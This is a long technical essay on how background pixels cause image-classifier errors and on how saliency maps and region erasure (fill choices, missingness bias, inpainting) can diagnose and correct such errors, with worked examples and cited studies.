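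By this method, background-driven errors made up 9.1% on ImageNet and fine-grained confusion 46.6%. The figures were 6.7% and 60.4% on CounterAnimals, a collection of animal photographs with an "easy" set in common surroundings and a "hard" set in uncommon ones. These must be percentages of errors, not of images, because 60.4% is more than the share of images CLIP misclassified in either set (32.1% of the easy images and 46.6% of the hard ones).

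The background caused 6.23% of CLIP's errors on easy images and 7.26% on hard ones, which *Concept Regions Matter* describes as nearly identical. As a share of all images in each set, however, these errors rise from 2.0% to 3.4%, an increase of about two-thirds. That increase accounts for only 1.4 of the 14.5 points by which CLIP did worse on the hard set, which supports the paper's view that most of the difference has other causes.

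The method probably undercounts background-driven errors as defined here. It prompts the segmentation program for both the named class and "foreground objects", so a bucket beside the labelled animal counts as foreground. Errors caused by such objects are among the 44.3% of ImageNet errors counted as neither background-driven nor fine-grained, but their number is unknown.

*Concept Regions Matter* also introduces COVAR, a test set of 33,000 images made by using an image-editing model to place 50 images from each of 33 classes in 20 settings, including a desert, a living room and a railway track. CLIP's accuracy was on average 23.78 points lower on these images than on the original photographs. It hardly changed for some classes and fell by more than 50 points for others. According to CCI, the background caused 15.6% of the errors on the new images.

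That share is too small to explain the whole drop. CLIP was wrong on 47.8% of the new images, so background-driven errors affected about 7.5% of all the new images. Even if all of these errors were new, they would account for less than a third of the 23.78-point drop. Editing may also have altered some of the objects. CCI would also miss errors caused by removing a familiar background that had supported the correct answer. For example, CLIP may mistake a shark in a living room for another fish because the sea is gone. The evidence for the wrong label is then on the shark, and erasing the living room would not restore the evidence the sea had provided.

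COVAR's strongest effect came from shrinking the object relative to the scene, in a version that extends the scene around it to up to eight times the original size. The background-driven share of errors rose from 15.6% to 33.9% for the same CLIP model and from 23.6% to 50.7% for another. In one case, an elephant on a railway track was classified as a "freight car" when it was small enough. This fits the arithmetic of the ship and the sky, even though the network is a transformer.

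### Small sets of pixels that are enough

The background may matter even where it shows nothing a person would recognise. Carter and colleagues looked for a "sufficient input subset", a minimal set of pixels that keeps the network's confidence in its answer above a threshold when all the other pixels are set to an average colour. Their basic procedure repeatedly masks the pixel whose removal lowers the confidence least. For an image with p pixels, this takes on the order of p² runs of the network, or about a million for a CIFAR-10 image. For ImageNet, they used gradients to estimate the effect of every pixel in one pass and masked many pixels at a time.

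On ImageNet, the CNN Inception v3 needed only 9.14% of the pixels on average to reach 90% confidence. Carter and colleagues found many of these pixels near the borders of the picture. They were mainly on the plate and table in a picture of a pizza, and in the sky in a picture of a traffic light. On CIFAR-10, people shown the most important 5% of pixels named the right class 19.2% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Carter and colleagues use the term "overinterpretation" for a network's confidence in such small sets of pixels.

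They also found that misclassified CIFAR-10 images had smaller sufficient subsets than correctly classified ones. A network normally needs more pixels to reach the threshold when its confidence is lower, so this is some evidence that the network relies on flimsier patterns when it makes errors.

The method does not show how many errors the background causes. Finding a sufficient set of pixels in the sky does not prove that the network ignored the traffic light, because the traffic light might have been sufficient too. The result also depends on the search procedure. On CIFAR-10, the subsets found by the gradient version were concentrated at the edges and those found by the basic version were not, yet both were sufficient.

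### Classifiers that score the whole picture

Some newer classifiers depend on the background because of how they score each class. They use a diffusion model, which generates pictures by gradually removing noise, guided by a caption. To classify an image, researchers add noise to it and have the model predict that noise once with each class's caption. The class with the smallest prediction error becomes the label. The error is summed over the whole image, so a large background contributes more to it than a small object.

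*How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (Fathi, Ayar and colleagues, 2026) compared a diffusion classifier with OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, on images from 20 classes with altered backgrounds. Their accuracy (%) was as follows.

| Background | Diffusion classifier | OpenCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.43 | 97.52 |
| Redrawn to suit the class name | 96.95 | 99.62 |
| Conflicting colour | 76.76 | 92.00 |
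| Conflicting texture | 72.38 | 90.10 |
| Removed | 81.30 | 97.14 |

The diffusion classifier lost 15 to 19 points with conflicting backgrounds. OpenCLIP lost 5.5 to 7.4, more than the roughly 2 points stated in the paper's text. Removing the background had almost no effect on OpenCLIP, but the diffusion classifier lost 10 points. Erasure would therefore affect the two models very differently, even though Fathi and colleagues chose an OpenCLIP model with the same text encoder as the diffusion classifier.

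### Why the estimates differ

The choice of images has the largest effect. The next table converts each share of errors into a share of all the images tested.

| Model and images | Method | Share of errors | Share of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-3B, ImageNet | human panel | 13.8% | 0.3% |
| ViT-3B, ImageNet | co-occurrence rule | 8.2% | 0.2% |
| CLIP, CounterAnimals, easy | region map | 6.2% | 2.0% |
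| CLIP, CounterAnimals, hard | region map | 7.3% | 3.4% |
| CLIP, COVAR with new backgrounds | region map | 15.6% | 7.5% |

Background-driven errors always make up between 6% and 16% of all errors, but their share of all images varies almost fiftyfold. An accurate model on familiar photographs makes few background-driven errors because it makes few errors of any kind.

The count also depends on what annotators are asked. For *ImageNet-X* (2022), annotators recorded how each ImageNet photograph differed from typical pictures of its class. They marked the background in 35,467 of the 50,000 validation images when they could choose several factors, but in only 14,743 when they had to choose the main one. These figures count unusual backgrounds, which do not necessarily cause errors. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) reports two further complications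 after a review of several hundred images. Some apparent reliance on the background came from bounding boxes that missed or only partly covered the object. In other cases the model was using secondary objects, such as the people in pictures of sports equipment.

When an error has two causes, its label depends on which category is checked first. One example is the cheetah in the snow that a classifier mistakes for a snow leopard. Peychev and colleagues check for similar classes first, so their program would probably record a fine-grained error. *Concept Regions Matter* checks the region first and would record a background-driven error if the map fell mainly on the snow. Both labels are reasonable, but only the background-driven one gives a reason to try erasing the background.

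Estimates from region maps also depend on the maps being accurate. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* found that two vision transformers predicted the object's class at background positions in about 90% of cases. The evidence for the class at those positions faded when the object was covered, so it had come from the object. A map based on such positions could wrongly show the background as the source of that evidence.

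None of these studies estimates the share of errors caused by the background in Bennett and Min's CIFAR-10 networks. If the share were also 6% to 16% there, the background would cause about 40 to 100 of VGG16's 643 errors. Even if erasure corrected all of them, there would be no net gain if it caused as many new errors, which would be 0.4% to 1.1% of the 9,357 images VGG16 classified correctly.

### Diagnosing one's own model

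ImageNet-9 offers a quick first check for an ImageNet classifier, since its images and masks already exist. As *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) describes, a model with 1,000 classes needs no retraining: the user adds up its probabilities for the ImageNet classes within each of the nine groups. A large gap between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand justifies a closer look at the model's errors on its own data:

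1. Draw errors at random and discard those where the label is wrong or the prediction is also correct, until about 200 remain. If 10% of these turn out to be background-driven, the true share is probably between 6% and 15%.
2. Outline the labelled object in each image, and treat all other objects as background.
3. Paste each object back onto its own background. Set aside any image whose predicted label changes, because pasting alone affects it.
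4. Paste the remaining objects onto plain grey and onto about ten backgrounds from other classes. Count an error as background-driven if the label becomes correct on grey and on most of the others.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with 200 correctly classified images, and count those that become wrong.
6. Scale both counts up to the whole test set. Go on to a saliency map and selective erasure only if the errors that could be corrected are numerous enough to matter, and use the second count as a warning of how many correct answers depend on their background.

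## Locating the responsible pixels with a saliency map

If the background causes enough errors to be worth correcting, the next step is to find which part of it to erase. Several methods can produce a saliency map, but for correcting errors the choice of method matters less than which of the network's outputs the map explains. For example, the pixels that most support "plane" may differ from those that favour "plane" over "ship".

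### Four ways to compute a map

The simplest map is the gradient. Write x(i) for the value of pixel i and S for the output to explain, such as the score of one class. Then

G(i) = ∂S/∂x(i),

which is the rate at which S changes when pixel i changes slightly and the others stay fixed. One backward pass through the network gives this rate for every pixel. Users often take absolute values, which discards whether brightening the pixel raises or lowers the score. A bigger problem here is that the gradient describes tiny changes, while erasure is a large one. If a clear sky has already raised the "plane" score as far as sky can raise it, darkening the sky slightly changes nothing. The gradient is then close to zero, even though blacking out the sky might lower the score a great deal.

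Integrated gradients reduce this problem by adding up gradients along a path from a baseline image b, usually all black, to the real image:

IG(i) = (x(i) − b(i)) × ∫ ∂S(b + α(x − b))/∂x(i) dα, with α running from 0 to 1.

In practice, a program averages the gradient over a limited number of steps, such as 20. The values for all pixels add up to S(x) − S(b), a property called completeness. With a black baseline, a black pixel always gets zero because x(i) − b(i) is zero, so the map cannot highlight a black night sky, even if the sky caused the error.

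Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, moved the calculation from the pixels to the last convolutional layer. With f(k, p) for the value of feature map k at position p, as before, and N positions,

a(k) = (1/N) Σ ∂S/∂f(k, p), summed over all positions p,

L(p) = max(0, Σ a(k) f(k, p)), summed over all maps k.

The weight a(k) measures how strongly feature map k affects the score. The second formula sums the feature maps, weighted by a(k), and sets negative totals to zero. In a network that ends in global average pooling, a(k) is proportional to the class weight w(c, k), so Grad-CAM gives the contributions M(c, p) from the ship and sky arithmetic, up to a constant factor and with negative values set to zero.

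A Grad-CAM map has the same resolution as the layer it uses. For VGG-16 and an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the map has 14 by 14 positions, each corresponding to a block of 16 by 16 pixels. The same layers would reduce a CIFAR-10 image to 2 by 2 positions, which is too coarse to separate a ship from its surroundings. Earlier layers have finer grids, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that maps from those layers were much worse at distinguishing between classes. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) also describes maps from shallow layers as noisy.

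Other methods hide parts of the image and record how the output changes, so they do not need access to the inside of the network. Occlusion slides a square across the image and computes

O(q) = S(x) − S(x with the square at position q covered).

For vision transformers, *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* removes one patch at a time instead, and the cluster-based mapping method for CLIP blocks attention to a group of patches. Hiding one region at a time can miss evidence that is repeated elsewhere in the image. If either half of the sky is enough for the model to predict "plane", covering one half barely changes the output.

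Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, hide random combinations of regions:

1. Draw a grid of 7 by 7 cells and set each cell to 1 or 0 with equal probability.
2. Enlarge the grid smoothly to slightly more than the size of the image, and cut an image-sized mask from it at a random offset.
3. Multiply the image by the mask, which darkens the pixels where the mask is low, and record the probability of the chosen class.
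4. Repeat this thousands of times, then average the masks, weighting each by its recorded probability.

With T masks, M(t, i) for the value of mask t at pixel i, P(t) for the recorded probability and m for the mean mask value, the map is

R(i) = (1 / (T m)) Σ P(t) M(t, i), summed over all masks t.

*Explaining by Removing* (2020) interprets R(i) as the mean prediction when pixel i stays visible. An irrelevant pixel therefore gets roughly the average probability over all masks, not zero, so only the differences between pixels are informative.

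The table compares the methods on an image of 224 by 224 pixels. The number of steps for integrated gradients and the size and spacing of the occlusion squares are common settings that can be changed.

| Map | What it measures | Resolution | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | effect of a tiny change to a pixel | single pixels | one forward and one backward pass |
| Integrated gradients | a pixel's share of the score difference from the baseline | single pixels | about 20 forward and backward passes |
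| Grad-CAM | support from a position in a late layer | 14 by 14 positions in VGG-16 | one forward and part of a backward pass |
| Occlusion | drop in score when a square is covered | squares of 64 by 64, moved 8 pixels at a time | 441 forward passes |
| RISE | mean probability when a pixel is visible | smooth blobs from a 7 by 7 grid | 4,000 to 8,000 forward passes |

Petsiuk and colleagues compared three of these methods on ImageNet by deleting pixels from most to least salient and tracking the probability of the predicted class. A smaller area under the resulting curve means that the map ranked influential pixels higher. For ResNet-50, the area was 0.108 with RISE, 0.123 with Grad-CAM and 0.142 with occlusion. RISE did best, but its advantage over Grad-CAM is modest given that it needs 8,000 passes through the network. The deletion test may also favour methods that work by hiding pixels,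 as RISE does.

### Which score to explain

A made-up image of four pixels shows the effect of choosing one score over another. For each class, a linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results.

| Pixel | Value | Ship weight | Plane weight | Adds to "ship" | Adds to "plane" | Adds to plane's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hull | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.90 | 0.36 | −0.54 |
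| Mast | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.15 | −0.15 |
| Sea | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 0.00 |
| Sky | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.20 | 1.40 | 1.20 |
| Total | | | | 2.60 | 3.11 | 0.51 |

The classifier labels this ship "plane". In a linear model, the gradient of the plane score is the list of plane weights, and here it ranks the sea first. The gradient of the ship score also ranks the sea first. Setting the sea to 0 doesn't change the label, because the sea is equally strong evidence for both classes. Both scores fall by 1.20, and "plane" still leads by 1.91 to 1.40.

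Now take the difference between the predicted and the true class as the output to explain:

D = S(plane) − S(ship).

The gradient of D is the plane weight minus the ship weight, which is 0 for the sea and 1.2 for the sky. Erasing the sky pixel changes the label to "ship", by a score of 2.40 to 1.71, and erasing any other single pixel leaves the label wrong. In general, erasure can correct an error only if it brings D below zero, so D is the natural quantity to map. Vermeire and Martens used the same comparison to guide their search for segments to remove.

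Integrated gradients with a black baseline would have ranked the sky first from the plane score alone, because in a linear model these gradients equal the contributions in the "Adds to 'plane'" column. That ranking depends on the sky's brightness. If the brightness were 0.8, the classifier would still choose "plane", by 2.83 to 2.56, but the sky would add only 1.12 to the plane score, and integrated gradients would rank the sea first. The map of D would still rank the sky first.

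For gradients and integrated gradients, the map of D, the predicted class's score minus the true class's score, is the predicted class's map minus the true class's map, as long as both maps keep their signs. Grad-CAM has to be run on D directly, because it removes the negative values from each class's map before the two can be subtracted. For RISE, the user can record the difference between the two classes' probabilities for each mask.

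A map based on probabilities already compares classes to some extent. With two classes, the softmax probability depends only on D. With more classes, the gradient of the log probability of class c is

Σ P(j) [∂S(c)/∂x(i) − ∂S(j)/∂x(i)], summed over all classes j.

The saliency map compares class c with every other class, weighting each of the others by its probability. If the network gives the true class a probability of 1%, that class has almost no effect on the map.

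Selvaraju and colleagues examined VGG-16's errors by making separate maps for the predicted and correct classes, and found that some apparently unreasonable predictions had reasonable explanations. They also proposed negating the gradient of a class's score to find regions whose removal would strengthen that class. On the four-pixel image, this would give a blank map for "ship", because every ship weight is positive. The map would not mark the sky, which slightly supports "ship" but supports "plane" far more.

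A saliency map for the wrong class can also be evidence against the idea that the background caused the error. In one photograph of sheep from Petsiuk and colleagues, ResNet-50 detected a cow, and the map for "cow" highlighted a black sheep. They suggest that the training data may have contained few black sheep. Erasing the field around the animals would be a poor way to correct that error.

The map of D requires the true label, so it can only diagnose known errors. On a new image, the runner-up class can replace the true class, but with many classes the runner-up may also be wrong.

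The substitution can also make a correct answer wrong. If the sky in the four-pixel image is 0.4 instead of 1.0, the classifier correctly chooses "ship", by 2.48 to 2.27. The pixel that most favours "ship" over the runner-up is now the hull, and erasing it changes the answer to "plane", by 1.91 to 1.58. Erasing only background pixels would prevent this, but the user would need to know which pixels belong to the object.

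### Whether a map depends on the trained network

A saliency map can look convincing just because it traces the outlines in a photograph, regardless of what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested for this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). First, they progressively replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, from the output back towards the input, and recomputed the map at each stage. They did this with an Inception v3 network for ImageNet and with smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Second, they trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until training accuracy exceeded 95%, then compared their maps with those of normally trained networks. A map that barely changes in these tests cannot explain what the network learned.

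The gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed the weight test because its maps hardly changed even when the network's weights were random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies these maps by Grad-CAM's, failed too. Selvaraju and colleagues had used Guided Grad-CAM to examine VGG-16's errors, so the fine detail in those maps is weak evidence about what caused the errors.

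Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The bird in a test photograph was still recognisable in the map after several stages of randomization. The map's rank correlation with the original stayed high when Adebayo and colleagues took absolute values, but fell to about zero almost immediately when they kept the signs. The formula multiplies the gradient by the pixel values, so the picture remains visible even when the gradient is noise. A user who looks only at the brightness of such a map could mistake the outline of a ship for evidence that the network used the ship.

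*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also found that the rank correlation for integrated gradients fell close to zero once the last layer was randomized. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the same check to a new kind of vision transformer and found that randomizing the weights changed the maps greatly. Passing the check shows that a map depends on the network's weights, but the map may still highlight the wrong pixels.

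### Whether a map reveals an unknown background cue

To test whether saliency maps find the right pixels, researchers need a network known to rely on a particular cue. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) created such networks by adding a small text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. The images were hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of ten dog breeds.

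They counted a network as relying on the cue if adding it to images the network had assigned to other classes moved more than 85% of them into the cue's class. For a normal network, the figure had to be below 10%. They then measured how closely each map matched an ideal map that highlighted only the cue, using a similarity index on which 1 means identical. As a rule of thumb, they treated scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and scores above 0.75 as high. The table gives the results for dog breeds.

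| Map | Tag, network relies on it | Tag, normal network | Blur, network relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.29 |
| Gradient averaged over noisy copies (SmoothGrad) | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.31 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.35 |

The maps highlighted the tag about as strongly when the network ignored it as when the network relied on it, so a user could learn almost nothing from them about whether the tag mattered to the network. The maps did somewhat better on X-rays. On hand X-rays, integrated gradients scored 0.67 when the network relied on the tag and 0.46 when it did not.

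Background blur is more like the sky behind a ship, because it covers a wide area and has no sharp outline. Scores for blur ranged from 0.13 to 0.35 across the three sets of images. However, an appendix table for hand X-rays gives values of 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same measure, which makes this result less certain.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). For classifiers that relied on a planted cue, the median rating was 4 among people who saw only predictions and 3 among those who also saw SmoothGrad maps. Telling participants which cues to look for did not lower the rating among those who saw the maps. The typical participant who saw the maps was therefore more cautious but did not reject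 the faulty classifier.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that maps may contain information that people cannot see. They used two datasets of simple computer-generated shapes and added a square, a stripe or noise to the images in one class. For each cue, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They trained a second classifier to tell whether an integrated-gradients map came from a network that relied on the cue, and tested it on maps from networks not used in its training.

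The second classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time on one collection and 99% to 100% on the other, compared with 50% for guessing. It beat guessing even on images from unaffected classes that did not contain the cue. Cardozo and colleagues could find no obvious sign of the cue in the maps of these images.

This only partly addresses the earlier result. To train the second classifier, a user needs many networks already known to rely on the cue, and nobody can collect those without suspecting the cue first. The classifier's output also describes the network as a whole, so it doesn't identify which pixels to erase.

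Some errors occur because a cue is missing from the image, and a saliency map of that image cannot highlight the missing cue. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a classifier for sheep and cows that learned to rely on a planted patch and then often mislabelled sheep without the patch as cows. Grad-CAM could not reveal the patch because it was absent from these images. Another method revealed it by tracing the prediction back to influential training images and the pixels that mattered in them. The shark in a living room may be an example of the same problem without a planted cue.

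Recent work also questions the common practice of judging maps by whether they fall on the labelled object. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) points out that this penalises an accurate map when the classifier uses the surroundings. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* makes a similar point about human judges, who may reject a map because it correctly highlights a shortcut they did not expect. A method chosen because its maps usually fall on the object could therefore be the wrong choice for diagnosing errors caused by the background.

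### What the mathematics rules out

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a limit on methods that are both complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP, another widely used method. Linearity means that if the score is a sum of separate functions, one for each pixel, a pixel's value in the map depends only on that pixel's function.

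Suppose a user wants to know whether the score responds when one pixel varies within some range around its current value. The user applies a rule to the map to decide. Sensitivity is the chance that the rule detects a response when there is one, and specificity is the chance that it reports none when there is none. Both refer to the least favourable network. If the possible networks include enough piecewise linear functions, as ordinary neural networks do, then every such rule satisfies

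specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Tossing a coin achieves equality, so no rule can guarantee anything better than a guess.

Very different networks can produce the same saliency map. Suppose only the sky affects the plane score, and the sky's brightness is 1.0. In one network, the score rises by 1.4 as the brightness goes from 0 to 0.5, then stays level. In another, the score rises steadily by 1.4 as the brightness goes from 0 to 1.0. Integrated gradients assigns the sky 1.4 in both cases, but darkening the sky slightly would change only the second network's score.

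The theorem does not directly cover erasure to black, because it concerns changes within a range that excludes at least part of the baseline. In this example, blacking out the sky would lower the score by exactly 1.4 in either network. But the map can also mislead about erasure when pixels interact. Suppose the plane score equals the brightness of the sky or the sea, whichever is brighter, with the sky at 1.0 and the sea at 0.8. Integrated gradients attribute the full 1.0 to the sky, but erasing the sky lowers the score by only 0.2, because the sea then determines it.

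Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks, including CNNs for CIFAR-10. They varied single pixels by up to 10% of their range and checked whether each map identified the pixels to which the output was most sensitive. On images, guessing did about as well as integrated gradients, SHAP, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the image. Small changes to single pixels are very different from blacking out a whole sky, so the experiment does not show that maps are useless for finding regions to erase. But it is a reason to be cautious about selecting individual pixels, as Bennett and Min did when they chose the top 5%.

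Bilodeau and colleagues recommend instead defining the question precisely and querying the network directly. In their ten-pixel example, finding out whether changes of 5% can move the output by more than 1% takes about 20,000 runs for a sensitivity above 90%. Testing whether one particular erasure corrects the label, however, takes only one run. Occlusion with D as the output is therefore a good default for known errors, since it measures how erasing each region affects the quantity that has to change, although the result still depends on the fill.

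### Checks before trusting a map

Three checks can catch the main failures:

1. **Randomize the weights.** Compute maps of D for a few dozen images, replace the last layer's weights with random ones, and compute the maps again. Continue towards the input. Compare the maps by rank correlation with their signs intact, and reject the method if the correlation stays high.
2. **Compare two methods.** Choose methods that work differently, such as Grad-CAM and occlusion, and use D for both. Some disagreement is normal: Selvaraju and colleagues found an average rank correlation of only 0.25 between these two on 2,510 images. It is more useful to compare the top tenth of each map, where two random selections would share about a tenth of their pixels. If the selected regions differ, erase each in turn and see which lowers D more.
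3. **Plant a known background cue.** Add a cue to the background of one class, train a copy of the network on those images, and confirm that adding the cue to other images changes their labels. Then check whether the map finds it. Run the same marked images through a network trained without the cue, because a map that highlights it there as well is giving a false alarm. The cue should resemble the suspected background, such as a pale gradient for sky, since a method that finds a sharp tag may still miss a blur.

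## Choosing how much to erase and what to put in its place

A saliency map ranks the pixels, but the user still has to decide how many to erase, in what shape, and what to put in their place. Any of these choices can change the predicted label. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a brain scan in which a vision transformer correctly detected a tumour. When they blacked out other patches and left the tumour visible, the model classified the scan as healthy.

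### When the fill itself changes the label

A CNN's filters slide over every position in an image, so each erased pixel needs a replacement value, called the fill, which the network processes like any other part of the image. Missingness bias is the shift in predictions that the fill itself causes. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) measured it on 10,000 ImageNet photographs in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. They divided each photograph into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and blacked out more and more of them in three orders: random, most salient first and least salient first.

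When half of each image was blacked out at random, ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "carton" and "crossword puzzle", which a grid of black squares slightly resembles. The shift appeared in all three erasing orders, and predictions changed quickly even when the least salient patches were erased first. Once a quarter of the image was black, the new predictions were largely unrelated to the picture. Jain and colleagues found the same bias in VGG-16 and Inception v3.

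ResNet-50 again changed its predictions quickly when tested on CIFAR-10 images enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels. The problem is harder to notice on CIFAR-10 because it has no "crossword puzzle" class to make the bias obvious. The bias can only push an image towards one of ten ordinary classes, and for a misclassified ship that class might happen to be "ship".

Sridhar and colleagues describe a way to measure the bias. Write p(c) for the share of unaltered images that receive label c, and q(c) for the share after random erasure. Then

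B = Σ q(c) log(q(c) / p(c)), summed over all classes c.

B is zero if erasure doesn't change how often the network predicts each label overall. Suppose a network normally predicts ten labels equally often, but after random erasure it labels 31% of the images "ship" and divides the rest evenly among the other nine labels. B is then about 0.17, using natural logarithms.

### How much to erase, and in what shape

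Background evidence is often thinly spread, so removing it may take a large erasure. In the invented example of the ship and the sky, "plane" leads by 52 points and each of the 43 sky positions contributes 4. Neutralising 5% of the picture would remove two or three positions and lower the lead by at most 12 points. The label changes only once 14 positions, or 29% of the picture, are gone, but ResNet-50's answers stopped relating to the image at a quarter. A small erasure may therefore fail to correct a real background-driven error, and if a larger one changes the label, the cause may be damage to the image.

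A reasonable compromise is to erase 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% of the image in turn, each time recording D, the predicted class's score minus the true class's score. If a wide sky caused the error, D should fall fairly steadily as more of the image is erased. A sudden jump in D is a reason to suspect that the fill is affecting the scores.

Erasing scattered single pixels removes little information. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) found a correlation of 0.89 between adjacent pixels on CIFAR-10, so an erased pixel's neighbours still contain most of its information. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in every ImageNet picture with the mean colour. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures still reached 63.5% accuracy, compared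 with 76.7% on intact ones.

Scattered erasure also disturbs the network. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) treats the isolation of erased pixels as a cause of falling scores separate from the loss of information. Connected regions are usually better on both counts, and Bennett and Min moved toward them by drawing boxes around salient pixels.

The best region size depends on the fill. In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) erased random regions step by step and averaged the probability that the model still gave its original answer. With plain colours, a few large regions disturbed the model less than many small ones. Generated fills worked better with small regions, because a small gap is easier to complete convincingly. The choice of fill affected the average most,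 with a typical spread of 0.188, compared with 0.074 for the number of regions, 0.055 for the choice of model and 0.037 for the shape of the regions.

### Sparing the object

To spare the object's pixels, as Bennett and Min did, the user needs a mask showing where the ship is.

- **Annotation** is the most dependable source where outlines exist. A rectangle also protects the sea and sky around the ship.
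- **A detector** draws rectangles automatically. It may fail on the same unusual images that the classifier gets wrong.
- **A segmentation model** gives a closer outline. The Segment Anything Model, for example, divides an image into regions without naming them, so a person or a rule still has to pick out the ship. A model that accepts the prompt "ship" requires the label in advance.

Erasing everything outside an object's exact outline can reveal the class through the shape of the erased area. If grey replaces everything except the ship, the edge of the grey area traces the ship's silhouette. Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on masks alone, with no image content. The masks marked the pixels that various saliency methods had selected in CIFAR-10 images. The network's accuracy was almost 80%, compared with 85% for a network given the full images.

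Blücher and colleagues found that when the fill was simple, regions that followed the outlines of objects helped models keep their original answers. If erasing the background corrects a label, the silhouette may therefore be part of the reason. Leaving an irregular margin of background around the ship reduces this risk, but it also keeps some of the background suspected of causing the error.

### Black, mean colour, blur and other simple fills

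"Set the pixels to 0" can mean two different things. A raw image stores black as 0. Before classification, most programs normalise each colour channel with

z = (x − μ) / σ,

where μ is the channel's mean over the training set and σ its standard deviation. After this step, 0 stands for the mean colour. With the usual ImageNet values for red, μ = 0.485 and σ = 0.229, black becomes −2.12. The instruction in Bennett and Min's algorithm therefore gives black boxes only if the user applies it before normalising. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, state that they use zero after normalisation, which gives a brownish grey on ImageNet.

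The table compares fills for the case where a user wants to remove a pale sky behind a ship.

| Fill | What remains of the sky | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Black | nothing | strong edges and unfamiliar patterns |
| Dataset mean | nothing | flat patches that are rare in photographs |
| Random noise | nothing | a texture that is rare in photographs |
| The region's own mean colour | colour and brightness | the network may still respond to sky |
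| Blur | colour and brightness | the network may still respond to sky |
| Interpolation from neighbouring pixels | the colour of any sky at the edge of the gap | remaining sky spreads back in |
| Tiled background | sky, if the tile shows sky | useful mainly for covering a separate object |
| Generated content | often a new sky | may restore or add evidence for a class |
| Dropped patches | nothing in those patches | needs a suitable model and has coarse edges |

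Changing the colour does not reliably solve the problem. Jain and colleagues repeated their ResNet-50 experiment, replacing black with the dataset mean, one random colour per image or a random colour per pixel, and got very similar results. They also ran LIME, which estimates the importance of regions by switching them on and off, with eight fill colours. For ResNet-50, the top-ranked regions agreed across colours barely more than randomly chosen regions would.

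Blur reduced the bias, but Jain and colleagues could still roughly tell what many completely blurred photographs showed. Blur is especially unsuitable for sky, which still looks like sky when blurred.

How a network was trained also affects its response to plain fills. Blücher and colleagues compared two ResNet-50 networks. One was trained with a newer procedure that included many artificial alterations to the images, and it still gave the right class high confidence when mean-coloured patches covered much of the picture, while the standard network did not. A fill that works for one network therefore needs to be tested again on another.

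Rong and colleagues proposed a fill that is harder to detect. They set each erased pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

x(i, j) = (1/6) × (sum of the four direct neighbours) + (1/12) × (sum of the four diagonal neighbours).

When neighbouring pixels are also missing, a program solves the equations for all of them together, then adds a little noise. A network trained to spot erased pixels found them almost perfectly when they were filled with a fixed colour, but made far more mistakes with this fill. The method works well for small gaps, but if a user erases most of the sky, the equations spread the colour of the remaining sky back across the gap, mixed with colours from the ship's edge.

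### How generated content can bring the evidence back

An inpainting model fills a gap by sampling the missing pixels m from an approximation of p(m | r), the distribution of what usually appears there given the remaining pixels r. It would usually fill a gap above a ship and a horizon with sky. The better the approximation, the more likely the model is to restore the evidence that the user wanted to remove.

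In an example from *Inpainting Insights* (Lindl, Chaves and Garreau, 2026), a mask covered three rose hips but missed some pixels at the edges. An inpainting model called LaMa used these remnants to redraw the fruit, and the classifier stayed confident. Widening the mask by 8 pixels removed the fruit from the filled image and sharply lowered the classifier's confidence. A wider mask also makes sense when erasing a separate background object, such as a bucket. But on 100 ImageNet images, the paper's average score for explanation quality was best with 3 extra pixels and worse with 8 than with none.

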